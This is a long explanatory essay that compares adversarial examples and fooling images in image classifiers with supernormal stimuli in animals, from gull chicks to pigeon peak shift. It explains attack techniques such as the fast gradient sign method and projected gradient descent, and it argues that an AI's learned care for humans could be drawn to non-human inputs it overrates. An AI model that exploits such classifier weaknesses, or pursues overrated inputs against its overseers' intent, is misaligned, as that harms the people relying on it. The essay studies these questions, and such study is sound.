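# Adversarial examples and fooling images as superstimuli for learned classifiers

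## The question and the argument behind it

An image classifier is a computer program that sorts pictures into kinds, such as "lion" or "school bus". Engineers make one by adjusting a general-purpose program, nearly always a neural network, until its answers match the labels people have given to a large collection of photographs. Classifiers made this way do well on new photographs, but they also give confident wrong answers to two sorts of constructed picture. An adversarial example is a natural picture altered slightly, usually too little for people to see, so that the classifier gets it wrong. A fooling image is a synthetic picture that looks like nothing to people but that a classifier confidently assigns to a class. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) named fooling images in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. One of their examples is white static that a trained network labels a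 lion with near certainty.

Animals make mistakes that look similar. A hungry herring gull chick pecks at the red spot on its parent's beak, and the parent brings up food. A stick with a red spot painted on it sets off the pecking too, according to the Swedish Museum of Natural History's *The herring gull*. Some dummies even outdo the parent: gull chicks peck faster at a thin red rod with three white stripes than at a real bill, an effect that Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, set out to explain. An artificial input that draws a stronger response than the natural thing the response is for is a superstimulus. (Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, say "supernormal stimulus".)

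The question is whether the static fools the classifier in the same way that the striped rod fools the chick. The chick hatches with its response, and a few simple cues trigger it, so it is not very surprising that a crude imitation works. The classifier learned its concept of a lion from many photographs, so one might have expected it to be harder to fool. Some writers on AI risk care about the answer because they want to know whether a machine's learned concept of a human being would be any more reliable than an instinct.

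### From a picture to an answer

To a computer, a colour picture is a grid of numbers. Birchfield's *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which each pixel has three numbers between 0 and 255, one each for red, green and blue. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, introduced the network now known as AlexNet. It takes pictures 224 pixels high and 224 wide, so each picture is a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers.

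Two numbers fix a point on a map, three fix a point in a room, and 150,528 fix a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, called image space. Every picture made of that many numbers is one point in this space. The number of possible pictures has more than 362,000 digits, and nearly all of these pictures are static. Pictures whose pixels differ only a little lie close together. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an all-black picture and an all-white one are about 388 units apart. Two photographs from ImageNet, the collection used to train AlexNet, are typically about 130 units apart, according to *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples and AI risk.

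From the list of pixel values the classifier computes one raw score for each class, its logit. Stanford CS231n (2025), a university course, has a toy case small enough to do by hand. The picture has four pixels, with values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The classifier multiplies each value by a weight and adds a fixed offset, so the score for "cat" is

0.2 × 56 − 0.5 × 231 + 0.1 × 24 + 2.0 × 2 + 1.1 = −96.8.

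The weights for "dog" are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0, with an offset of 3.2, and they give a score of 437.9, easily the highest. AlexNet does this kind of arithmetic in eight successive layers with 60 million weights. Between most of the layers it replaces negative results with zero, so its final scores are not a plain weighted sum of the pixels.

A formula called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. In the notation of Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, where S_c is the logit of class c and the sum runs over all the classes, it is

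$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_{k} \exp S_k}$$

P_c is the classifier's confidence in class c. It lies between 0 and 1, and the confidences of all the classes sum to 1. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become confidences of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Adding 100 to all three logits would not change those confidences. Confidence measures how far one class is ahead of the others, so it is a poor guide to how well the picture suits the class in absolute terms. Simonyan and colleagues worked with logits because confidence in a class can be raised just by lowering the other classes' scores. Confidence also cannot exceed 1, so if a good photograph of a lion already gets 0.9999, no static can beat it by more than 0.0001. A superstimulus's stronger response than the real thing's would therefore have to show up in the logits.

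### What training covers

A new network has random weights, so its scores are useless. Training adjusts the weights through many small corrections. For each batch of labelled photographs, the computer calculates how much raising each weight slightly would change the probability of the correct labels. The resulting list of slopes, one per weight, is called the gradient. The computer moves every weight a little in the direction that raises that probability, then takes the next batch. Krizhevsky and colleagues used batches of 128 and about 1.2 million photographs from the web, which crowd workers had labelled, in 1,000 classes. On test photographs not used in training, the network's top five guesses missed the right label only 17% of the time, far better than any earlier system.

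Nobody knows how to write down rules for telling a parrot from a pigeon in a photograph, so classifiers learn from labelled examples instead. *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision* treats adversarial examples as a small version of the problem of aligning AI with human intentions. The essay describes the dataset as the way to convey human vision to a machine, and calls the resulting agreement between people and networks striking, given how little a brain and a network have in common.

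That agreement holds for a particular kind of picture. The training distribution is the population from which the training examples come, in which some kinds of image are more common than others. For AlexNet, it is roughly the photographs that people put on the web. The test photographs came from the same population, so a good test score is evidence only about photographs, which are a tiny part of image space. The network's behavior on other images is a by-product of weights that the engineers chose for other reasons.

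### Turning the gradient on the pixels

The calculus that gives a slope for every weight can just as easily give one for every pixel. With the weights held fixed, the pixel gradient measures how much a class's score would change if each pixel got slightly brighter.

For the four-pixel classifier it takes no work at all, because the pixel gradient of the cat score is simply the list of cat weights: 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0. Brightening the fourth pixel raises "cat" the most, and it does nothing for "dog", whose weight there is 0. Now set the fourth pixel to 255 and the other three to 0. The cat score is 511.1, the dog score is 3.2, and the classifier is all but certain that three black squares and a white one are a cat. (The weights are a classroom illustration, so this demonstrates the mechanism and says nothing about trained networks.)

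In a deep network, the pixel gradient changes from one point in image space to the next, so the search has to proceed in steps. An example in course notes from the University of Toronto uses AlexNet with its weights frozen. The search starts from a random picture and takes 100 small steps, each meant to raise the probability of "Samoyed", a fluffy white dog. The resulting picture does not look like a dog, and according to the notes, trying for "corn" will also fail.

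A search that starts from a photograph and can change each pixel only slightly produces adversarial examples. A search that starts from static, with no such limit, tends to produce fooling images. The pixel gradient is convenient for these searches but not essential. Nguyen and colleagues also used an evolutionary algorithm, which alters images at random and keeps those that score higher, using only the network's confidence.

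### Triggers, concepts and care

The chick's response is innate, while the classifier's is learned. Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, held that innate behaviour responds only to a few parts of a situation, which he called sign stimuli, and never to the whole. A robin defending its territory will attack a tuft of red feathers but ignore a complete stuffed young robin whose breast is still brown. A hardwired trigger is an inborn response like this one, set off by a few simple cues. A learned concept is whatever a system has acquired from examples that lets it classify inputs as belonging to a kind. Each has a referent, the things in the world that it ought to pick out. The referent is rival robins for the robin's trigger and lions for the classifier's concept "lion".

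Tinbergen thought that many learned reactions, perhaps all, depend on a different type of stimulus from innate ones. One of his cases suggests that learning makes an animal harder to fool. A male cichlid fish raised in isolation courted very crude models, even a silvery ball, while males raised normally courted no model, however lifelike. Crude dummies did, however, provoke both the isolated male and the normal males to fight. Learned and innate responses are also not always separate. Ross-Smith found that experience quickly adjusted the innate pecking of gull chicks.

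Human care also seems to depend partly on cues. A doll's round face and large eyes can draw some tenderness from people who know it is a doll. If engineers gave an AI a care for humans that relied on a few such cues, it would probably respond to things that had the cues but weren't human, as the robin responds to red feathers.

The hope is that they would not have to. An AI that learns from an enormous record of human life would acquire a concept of "human" much richer than any cue, and perhaps its care could attach to that concept. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* gives this hope some support by reporting Katja Grace's observation that image generators easily produce realistic faces. They learn from pictures to include details such as nostrils, which a programmer writing out the rules for a face might forget. Other writers are unconvinced. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page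 accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers that caring about humans in the right way is a narrow target.

### The argument against the hope

The comparison with superstimuli supplies one argument that the richer concept would fail too. Set out in steps, it runs like this:

1. Hardwired triggers have superstimuli.
2. Trained classifiers respond strongly to inputs far from the referents of their concepts.
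3. The fault lies in the learned concept, and not only in how people found the inputs.
4. Learned preferences share the fault.
5. An AI acting on such a preference would find those inputs and choose them.

If all five hold, an AI that has learned to care for humans could come to care for something that is not human, just as the chick comes to peck at a rod.

Premise 1 rests on experiments with dummies and recordings. The gull results are the classic evidence, but not every supposed superstimulus works. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* describes an experiment in which researchers played the begging calls of cuckoo nestlings to barn swallows, predicting that the parents would bring more food. The males brought less, and the females either brought less or did not change, depending on which species had raised the cuckoo. The animal experiments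 provide a precedent for the idea that a response can work well on the things an animal normally encounters and still go wrong on something artificial, although nothing about machines follows from them.

The evidence for premise 2 comes from fooling images, adversarial examples, and measurements of how much of image space a network assigns to each class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, call the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to one class its perceptual manifold. They estimated that for a standard ImageNet classifier this set extends along more than 130,000 of the 150,528 dimensions, whereas natural photographs of one class vary along roughly 20. But a superstimulus must produce a stronger response than the real thing, not just a strong one. If static only ties with a photograph of a lion,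 nothing would lead a system choosing between the two to favour the static. So the argument also needs comparisons between the logits of optimised images and those of real ones.

The technical dispute is over premise 3. Image space is so large that a determined search might find bizarre exceptions to almost any concept, even a serviceable one. The samples that Salvatore and colleagues measured came from such a search, which started from random static and moved up the pixel gradient. But *Ironing Out the Squiggles* notes that a picture made to fool one network often fools others, which would be odd if each network merely had its own random flaws. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, say there is no consensus on the mechanism. They propose that networks can be fooled because they store more features than they have neurons, so the features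 overlap. Tests on monkeys and people also bear on this premise. If brains can be fooled in the same way, the fault is not unique to machines, and a learned concept may be able to have it and still be good enough to rely on.

A system can tell lions from non-lions without wanting any lions. Premise 4 moves from labels to preferences, and the most direct evidence for it would be images optimised to be liked. One commenter also argued by analogy in an online discussion of *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, a paper on monkey vision. The paper found that neurons in the monkey's visual system are about as easy to mislead as a network trained on altered pictures that kept their correct labels. The commenter supposed that abstract concepts are about as robust as visual ones, and concluded that a machine's concept of "good" could be as robust as a person's. The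 thread also contains the reverse argument, that if a superintelligence arranged someone's surroundings to excite their sense of virtue as much as possible, the scene would feel extremely virtuous to that person and to nobody else.

Premise 5 concerns what an AI would do, and experiments on classifiers provide only indirect evidence about it. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* argues that a function that judges actions correctly almost every time on natural inputs is not safe for guiding an enormous search through unnatural ones, because the search will favour whatever scores highest, including actions the function overrates by mistake. How far this applies depends on how the AI makes its choices. Someone who feels tender towards a doll would still save a real baby first, because they know which is which and act on that knowledge. An AI might likewise save a real human before a dummy. But its knowledge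 of the difference would also be a learned concept, so premise 3 would apply to it.

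## Superstimuli in animals, inborn and learned

The experiments with dummies have some flaws, but together they show that an artificial object can provoke a stronger response than a natural one. Learned responses can have superstimuli too. Pigeons acquire them through ordinary training, and so do very small neural networks. These results are evidence against what people who compare classifiers with animals tend to assume, which is that dummies fool the chick because its response is inborn and that a learned response would be harder to fool.

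### What counts as a superstimulus

An input is a superstimulus for an animal if three things are true:

1. The animal already has a response, and there is some natural thing that the response is for.
2. The input is artificial, or at any rate outside the range of things that shaped the response.
3. The animal responds more strongly to the input than to the natural thing.

Many famous dummies have never been fairly tested against the natural stimulus. The robin that attacks a tuft of red feathers shows that red feathers are enough to start a fight, but not that the tuft provokes a robin more than a live rival does. Tinbergen describes male sticklebacks that courted a crude dummy with a swollen belly more intensely than a complete dead female with a flat one, but the comparison didn't include the natural object of that courtship, a live female swollen with eggs. Tinbergen himself advised testing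 the best dummy against the live animal as well, because any remaining difference in response means that the dummy still lacks something.

The animal's state can also mislead the experimenter. A bird that has gone long enough without a mate will respond to nearly anything, so its response doesn't show a preference. Tinbergen repeats a report of a hand-reared corn crake that mated with a woman's hand. The order of the tests matters too. A stickleback that has just fought one dummy stays readier to fight for several minutes, so a weak dummy shown straight afterwards will seem more effective than it is.

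### A striped rod against a cardboard head

Tinbergen and Perdeck published their main gull experiments in 1950. They showed newly hatched herring gull chicks a series of slightly altered model heads and compared how much the chicks pecked at each. Models with a long, narrow bill drew more pecks than normal ones. Because of this result, Hailman included an extremely long, thin bill among the models for another species in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*. The herring gull chicks responded most strongly to a long, thin, striped red rod, which hardly resembles a head.

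Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test the effect statistically, so the better evidence comes from Ross-Smith, who repeated the comparison with lesser black-backed gulls, a close relative. She used 31 chicks that had hatched in an incubator about a day earlier and had never seen a gull's bill. Each chick saw each model once, for 30 seconds, in random order. On average, the chicks pecked the rod 21.7 times and a flat card head in profile 17.1 times. In a second experiment, with 22 chicks, the rod drew twice as many pecks as the card head, 20.9 against 10.4. In a third, the two were too close to separate, at 22.0 and 20.1. The other models in the third experiment each had three of the rod's four distinguishing features, and the chicks pecked often at nearly all the models. Ross-Smith suggests that the presence of so many attractive models may have raised the chicks' pecking in general.

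All of these comparisons used a card head, which is a weaker stimulus than a living parent. This may not matter much for day-old chicks. Ross-Smith found that flat models appeal to very young chicks, and that chicks raised in the nest turn towards solid models and real heads as they get older. Still, the comparisons show only that the rod drew a stronger response than a card head. To conclude that it would also draw a stronger response than a living parent, one has to assume that newly hatched chicks treat the card head and the parent alike.

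The second experiment also tested which features do the work. Ross-Smith took the card head and gave it one feature of the rod at a time:

| Model | Mean pecks in 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| Plain card head | 10.4 |
| Card head with a thin bill | 10.5 |
| Card head with a long bill | 11.1 |
| Card head with a red bill | 13.9 |
| Card head with three white stripes on the bill | 17.1 |
| Striped red rod | 20.9 |

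The gains from the four separate features add up to about 10.9 pecks, and the rod's lead over the plain head was 10.5. So the chick's response looks roughly like a sum, with each cue adding to it independently of the others. Tinbergen had described the same pattern in other animals. Male grayling butterflies chase dark, fluttering, nearby objects, and an experimenter can make a gliding white model more attractive to them either by painting it dark or by making it flutter. The four-pixel classifier computes its score for "cat" in a similar way, and adding up cues has the same weakness in animals. An object with enough of the cues can get a stronger response than the parent does, even if it doesn't look like a parent.

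The effects of separate features stop adding up for the strongest stimuli, though. Removing one feature from the rod did not reduce pecking by that feature's share, perhaps because the chicks were already pecking about as fast as they could. Increasing a feature does not always increase pecking, either. When Ross-Smith tried rods of different thicknesses on 54 chicks, pecks rose from 13.3 for a 1 mm rod to 18.6 for rods of 3 and 4.5 mm, then fell to 15.7 at 12 mm. Similarly, a larger red spot on a normal-looking bill does not always draw more pecks. *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot on the parental bill* (Velando, Kim and Noguera, 2013) found that spot size strongly affected begging within the natural range. Ross-Smith's chicks pecked less at small spots but did not distinguish between medium and large ones.

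The rod's strongest feature, its white stripes, does not occur on the parents. When ten chicks could choose between two red strips of card, one plain and one with three stripes 3 mm wide, they pecked the striped one 16.3 times on average and the plain one 1.4 times. Tinbergen and Perdeck had proposed that the rod works because a chick crouching under its parent first sees the bill from below, where it looks narrow and the spot looks like a long red streak. This does not explain why stripes attract chicks, beyond the contrast they add. The proposal also failed a direct test, in which a card model of the underside of the head drew 16.2 pecks, no more than the profile did.

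Another possibility is that the rod looks like food. In the first week, parents feed their chicks many worms and small fish, which are often long, reddish and ringed. Ross-Smith cites an earlier experiment in which chicks peeped at models of heads but stayed almost silent in front of rods, even while pecking at them vigorously. Her own chicks tended to choose food that shared the rod's colour, thinness or stripes. She regards this as some evidence for the idea, but could not rule out that the rod merely happens to excite the chick's nervous system.

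This affects whether the rod meets the definition. If the chick takes the rod for a worm, the rod should be compared with a worm, and the chick's preference for it over a cardboard parent is weaker evidence than it seems. We can't say that a response has gone to the wrong object until we know what the right object is. Finding that out takes experiments for a chick but seems easier for a classifier, because people chose the label.

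### The experiment Tinbergen never ran

Other experiments with gulls tested the colour of the spot, and textbooks often confuse the two lines of work. The colour experiments began before Tinbergen. He reports that the ornithologist Goethe offered chicks two stuffed gull heads, one in natural colours and one with the red spot painted over in yellow. Two chicks taken from a nest pecked 66 times at the natural head and 26 times at the other. In the late 1940s Tinbergen extended the test to other colours, using cardboard heads with patches of various colours on their yellow bills.

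In Tinbergen's original data, the chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one, although the study is usually described as showing a preference for red. Tinbergen later blamed his method, because he had shown the red-patched model more often than any of the others and the chicks might have tired of it. He adjusted the figures accordingly. His later publications departed further from the data and eventually described an experiment he had never carried out, in which every model was shown equally often. In *The red spot*, Talpa quotes a *Nature* news report that compares the study to an anecdote that grew a little with each retelling. Carel ten Cate, a biologist at Leiden, discovered the discrepancies in data sheets that Tinbergen had left there when he moved to Oxford. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of ten Cate's, recalls that he thought for some time about what to do with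 this knowledge before he published it.

ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, ran both versions with replicas of the old models. When they showed the red patch more often than the rest, as Tinbergen had actually done, it again failed to come first. When they showed all the models equally often, red won, and the other models kept the same order. The extra showings had cost the red model a disproportionate share of the chicks' interest. So Tinbergen's guess about his own mistake was right, and his corrected figures were a fair match for the real ones, although he had no business presenting them as observations.

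Neither version provides evidence about the striped rod, but the episode shows that the third condition can be misjudged. The black patch, which no herring gull parent has in that place during the breeding season, drew more pecks than the natural red one only because the chicks had grown used to the red one. Someone who took the raw counts at face value would have called the black patch a superstimulus. Ross-Smith's random order protects her averages against this problem. She needed it because in the test with 31 chicks, whichever model came third drew fewer pecks than whichever came first.

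### Eggs, tails and songs

Adult gulls, like chicks, respond to dummies. An adult herring gull will sit on many rounded objects, and Tinbergen found that blue, yellow, black and white eggs all worked equally well. When given a red wooden egg, the bird alternated between starting to sit down, because of the shape, and pecking, because of the colour. These tests show that a wide range of objects can trigger sitting, but they don't show a superstimulus, because no egg in the series worked better than the normal one.

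In other egg experiments, birds did prefer dummies to real eggs. The experimenter typically puts a dummy and a real egg (or two dummies) beside the nest and records which one the bird goes to first. The best-known picture from this work shows an oystercatcher trying to brood a giant egg that it can barely straddle. Ross-Smith's review lists supernormal responses to egg size or colour in oystercatchers, herring gulls, greylag geese and pied flycatchers. Of all the animal cases, these come closest to the worry about misplaced care, because the bird gives warmth and time to painted wood or plaster while its own egg can go cold.

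The same review covers courtship. Female widowbirds favoured males whose tails an experimenter had lengthened. Male silver-washed fritillaries, a kind of butterfly, respond most to a wing-flash faster than any female's. In a few cases, animals prefer a trait that their own species lacks. Least auklets, small seabirds whose males have no crest, prefer males with the crest of a related species. Females of one South American frog prefer a mating call that ends with an extra note their own males never produce.

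Biologists have two main explanations for such preferences. The response may have evolved for something else, such as finding red food, and carried over into courtship. Or it may be a by-product of the species adapting to the fairly small number of things its members actually meet. A quirk in how the animal would respond to a crest does no harm while there are no crests, so selection does not remove it. A classifier's behaviour outside its training distribution is a by-product in the same sense.

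This explanation can also apply to learned responses, because an animal that learns also meets only a small number of examples and must respond somehow to everything else.

### How an animal learns a superstimulus

Psychologists found learned superstimuli in pigeons. Suppose a pigeon gets food for pecking at a small disc lit green. If the experimenter changes the colour slightly, the pigeon still pecks, but less often, and the rate keeps falling as the colour moves further from the rewarded one in either direction. This spreading of a response to similar inputs is called generalisation. It doesn't produce a superstimulus on its own, because the pigeon still pecks most at the rewarded colour.

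The result changes if the pigeon also learns that a neighbouring colour brings no food. In 1959 Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at green light with a wavelength of 550 nanometres. Some of the birds saw only that light. Others also saw a second light that never brought food, at 555, 560, 570 or 590 nanometres depending on the group, which is towards yellow. Hanson then stopped the food and tested all the birds on a range of wavelengths. Those that had seen only the rewarded light pecked most at 550. Birds that had learned to ignore a nearby unrewarded light pecked most at about 540, which had never brought them food. Psychologists call this movement of the peak away from the unrewarded light peak shift, and it was smaller when the unrewarded light was further from 550.

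The usual explanation goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Spence. *The nature of discrimination learning in pigeons* (2008) credits him with the idea that a tendency to respond and a tendency to hold back both spread to similar stimuli and then interact. A small example shows how this moves the peak. Let x be the position of a stimulus on a scale such as wavelength, with the rewarded stimulus at x = 0 and the unrewarded one at x = 1. Reward produces excitation of exp(−x²/2), which is highest at the rewarded stimulus and falls away evenly on either side. The absence of reward produces inhibition of the same shape, half as strong and centred on the unrewarded stimulus. The animal's response is the difference:

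$$R(x) = e^{-x^2/2} - 0.5\,e^{-(x-1)^2/2}$$

At the rewarded stimulus, excitation is 1 and inhibition is about 0.30, which leaves a response of 0.70. The response peaks at 0.74 at x = −0.29, where excitation has dropped to 0.96 but inhibition has dropped more, to 0.22. At the unrewarded stimulus, the response is only 0.11.

The peak shifts because the two curves have different slopes at the rewarded stimulus. The excitation curve is flat at its top, so a small step to the left reduces excitation by almost nothing. The inhibition curve is steep at that point, so the same step reduces inhibition much more. The net response keeps rising to the left until excitation falls as fast as inhibition, at −0.29. If the unrewarded stimulus were at x = 3 instead, hardly any inhibition would reach the rewarded one, and the peak would move only to about −0.02. Hanson's results have the same pattern.

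The model gets the position of the shifted peak about right but its height wrong. Subtraction can only lower a response, so the shifted peak of 0.74 is below the 1.0 that reward alone would have produced. But Hanson's birds that were trained with an unrewarded neighbouring wavelength pecked more at their shifted peak than the other birds pecked at 550 nm. This error doesn't matter for superstimuli, which depend on the peak's position because the comparison is between two stimuli for the same animal.

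By the three conditions, the 540 nanometre light is a superstimulus. The pigeon had a response, the light was outside its training, and it drew more pecks than the light the response was for. No ancestor of the pigeon has to come into it. (One might object that a pigeon's colour vision is inborn. So it is, but the bird had no particular attachment to 550 nanometres until Hanson gave it one.)

Peak shift also occurs with faces. In *Chickens prefer beautiful humans* (2002), researchers trained chickens to react to an average female human face but not to an average male one, or the reverse. The birds' preferences among other faces agreed with the sexual preferences of university students. The paper concludes that human preferences arise from general properties of nervous systems rather than from adaptations specific to faces.

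jefftk (2013), in *Chickens Prefer Extrapolated Examples*, thinks there is a simpler and less interesting explanation. The researchers had averaged 70 photographs into one male and one female face and trained just six chickens to peck at one and ignore the other. A bird with that training should respond most to a face that goes beyond the rewarded average, in the direction away from the unrewarded one. That is ordinary peak shift, and it would be there whether or not people found the same faces attractive. The criticism seems fair as far as human beauty is concerned, because the students' preferences could have the same shape for some other reason. For present purposes the simpler explanation is the more useful one. A chicken has no instinct about human faces, so whatever superstimulus it had for them was one that it had learned.

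Something like peak shift may also happen outside the laboratory. Many young birds learn from their parents what a mate should look like. Because the parents differ, the young bird has one example to approach and one to avoid. Ross-Smith notes that biologists have used peak shift to explain why some birds then prefer mates with exaggerated features.

### Small networks as stand-ins for animals

In *Selection of exaggerated male traits by female aesthetic senses* (1993), Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak studied the question with very small artificial neural networks. Each network had a small grid of input cells representing the eye, a layer of intermediate cells, and a single output cell that gave the strength of the response. The networks had to recognise a simple pattern representing a male of the right species and ignore other patterns. To imitate natural selection, the researchers copied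 the networks with random changes and kept the copies that did best, over many generations. They then tested the final networks on patterns that had not been used during selection. Some exaggerated versions of the male, such as one with a longer tail, produced a higher output than the male the networks had evolved to recognise.

Nobody had selected for that preference. It arose for the same reason as the pigeon's, because the network had to separate one pattern from others and its output kept rising for patterns more extreme than the one it had to recognise. When Enquist and Arak let the male pattern evolve too, it drifted towards the exaggerated form. They offered this as an explanation for showy traits like long tails, which biologists had mostly explained as advertisements of health.

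In a 1995 reply, *An exaggerated preference for simple neural network models of signal evolution?*, Marian Dawkins and Tim Guilford objected that networks this simple are a poor guide to real nervous systems. A network of a few dozen cells may have biases that a brain with many millions would not. This objection is hard to dismiss for birds, and only experiments on birds can settle it. It has less force for image classifiers, because there the network is itself the object of study, not a model of something else. The remaining doubt is whether a bias in a very small network would persist in one as large as AlexNet, which researchers have tested directly.

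Enquist and Arak's networks inherited their ability to recognise the male, so on their own they provide little evidence about learning. *The Evolution of Signal Form* (Kamo, Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2002) compared inherited and learned recognition by simulating signals and receiver networks that evolved together. In some runs the networks inherited their recognition, and in others each network had to learn it during its own lifetime. Biases in recognition could push signals towards costly exaggeration in both cases, and in some circumstances learned recognition produced more exaggerated signals than inherited recognition did. If learning protected receivers against superstimuli, one would expect it to limit the exaggeration.

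### What is left of the contrast

Ross-Smith reports that Ghirlanda and Enquist regard supernormal responses and peak shift as essentially the same phenomenon, which ethologists found in inborn behaviour and psychologists found in learned behaviour. She more cautiously places the two on a continuum, according to how far experience can change the response. On either view, there is no reason to expect a concept to be free of superstimuli just because it is learned.

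Learning can still make an animal harder to fool. The male cichlids that grew up among real females would not court any dummy, probably because they had learned to respond to a whole live fish, with its movements and many small details, and no dummy had them all. Hanson's pigeons learned to separate two lights that differed in a single respect, and this training created their bias. A classifier's training covers a great deal of detail, like the cichlids' experience, but it also consists entirely of telling each class apart from the others, 999 of them in AlexNet's case. These are the conditions for peak shift, so some exaggerated images of lions would probably score higher than real ones.

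Nearly all the animal superstimuli on the list are recognisable cues in exaggerated form. The widowbird's tail is still a tail, the giant egg is still an egg, and 540 nanometres is a green close to the one that brought food. In the worked example, the best stimulus is less than a third of a unit from the rewarded one, and the response has fallen to 0.01 by x = −3. The striped rod comes closest to being an exception, but it is red and about the right size to peck at, and a person who knows what gull chicks eat can make a reasonable guess at the resemblance. Peak shift gives no reason to expect a strong response to something with no visible resemblance to the original cue, which is how the images that fool classifiers, such as white static, look to people.

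## Small changes that alter a classifier's answer

In peak shift, an animal's strongest response moves slightly beyond the stimulus it learned to respond to. Adversarial examples cause a stranger error, in which the altered picture looks the same to people but the classifier puts it in a different class.

### How small is small

Let f be a classifier, x a picture that it labels correctly, and y the correct label. An adversarial example is a picture x + δ that satisfies

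$$f(x+\delta) \neq y, \qquad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon, \qquad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

Here δ is a list of changes, one for each of the n pixel values, and ε is the limit on their size. The last condition keeps every value between black and full brightness. In a "targeted" attack, which aims for a particular wrong answer t, the first condition becomes f(x + δ) = t. A small ε is a proxy for how the change looks to people, which the definition doesn't include directly.

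Researchers measure the size of δ with a norm. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, explain the usual three:

- The 0-norm counts how many pixels change, however large the changes are.
- The 2-norm is straight-line distance in image space, the measure by which two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 units apart.
- The ∞-norm is the largest change to any single value, however many values change.

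A common limit in the ∞-norm is ε = 8/255, which lets each value change by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A red value of 120, for example, can become anything from 112 to 128. Even if all 150,528 values in an AlexNet-sized picture change by the full 8, the Euclidean distance from the original is only about 12 when values are scaled from 0 to 1. That is less than a tenth of the distance to another photograph.

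None of these norms measures visibility very well. Tanay and Griffin (2016) point out in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that the ∞-norm gives the same size to a change in one corner pixel as to a change of the same amount in every pixel.

### Ostriches and a gibbon

Serban and colleagues report that researchers were already fooling simple spam filters in 2004 by editing the emails. Deep networks surprised people because such small changes could fool them. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change, in the 2-norm, that would give a picture a label of their choosing. The exact minimum is too hard to compute, so they used a standard optimisation routine that balanced the size of the change against the probability of the chosen label. They found a visually almost identical,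 misclassified version of every picture they tried, on every network they studied. They made AlexNet label every photograph in a varied, randomly chosen set "ostrich". The average change to a pixel value was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps.

Random noise affects a classifier much less than adversarial changes do. On MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise more than 15 times as large made the digits hard for people to read, but the network still labeled about half of them correctly. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets scattered through image space, like the rational numbers among the real numbers. One would lie arbitrarily close to any image, but a random draw would almost never hit one.

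In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph that GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They changed the pixel values by 0.007, and GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, gives both confidence figures. The original illustration also shows the change by itself, amplified for display, as Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*.

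According to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, the change to the panda is too small to alter the whole numbers stored in an ordinary image file. It exists only in the more precise numbers that the network receives. Not all adversarial examples depend on such precision. OpenAI describes some that still fooled a classifier after being printed on ordinary paper and photographed with a phone.

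### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues made their panda with a single calculation:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

J is the loss that training is meant to reduce, and it is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient of J with respect to the pixels shows which way to move each value to increase J. The fast gradient sign method applies the sign function to this gradient, which keeps only the direction for each value, +1 or −1, and discards the size. Every value therefore moves by exactly ε, the most that the ∞-norm limit allows.

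The method is crude but works well. With ε = 0.25 on the digits, a simple linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered pictures wrong, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A deeper network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change of 0.25 is easy to see, but people can still read the digits easily.

A single step can fail to find an adversarial example because the pixel gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and brings any pixel value more than ε from the original back within that limit. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, calls this the standard test of a classifier and says the one-step method underestimates how badly a network can fail. Weak attacks also made one defence, defensive distillation, look effective. It seemed to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%, until *Towards Evaluating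 the Robustness* (2016) introduced three attacks, tailored to three distance measures, that always succeeded against it.

### How tiny changes add up

Why would a change of 0.007 matter at all? Goodfellow and colleagues' answer starts from a classifier like the four-pixel one, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus an offset:

$$S(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i + b$$

If the picture changes from x to x + δ, the original values and the offset cancel out of the difference:

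$$S(x+\delta) - S(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \delta_i$$

No single δ can exceed ε in either direction. Where a weight is positive, raising the pixel by ε adds ε times the weight to the score. Where it is negative, lowering the pixel by ε adds ε times the weight's absolute value. The best choice for every pixel at once is therefore to move by ε in the direction of the weight's sign, and the score rises by

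$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n$$

where m is the mean absolute weight. No other change within the limit can raise the score further. The limit ε applies to each pixel separately, so it doesn't get any tighter as the picture gets bigger, while the total effect grows with the number of pixels.

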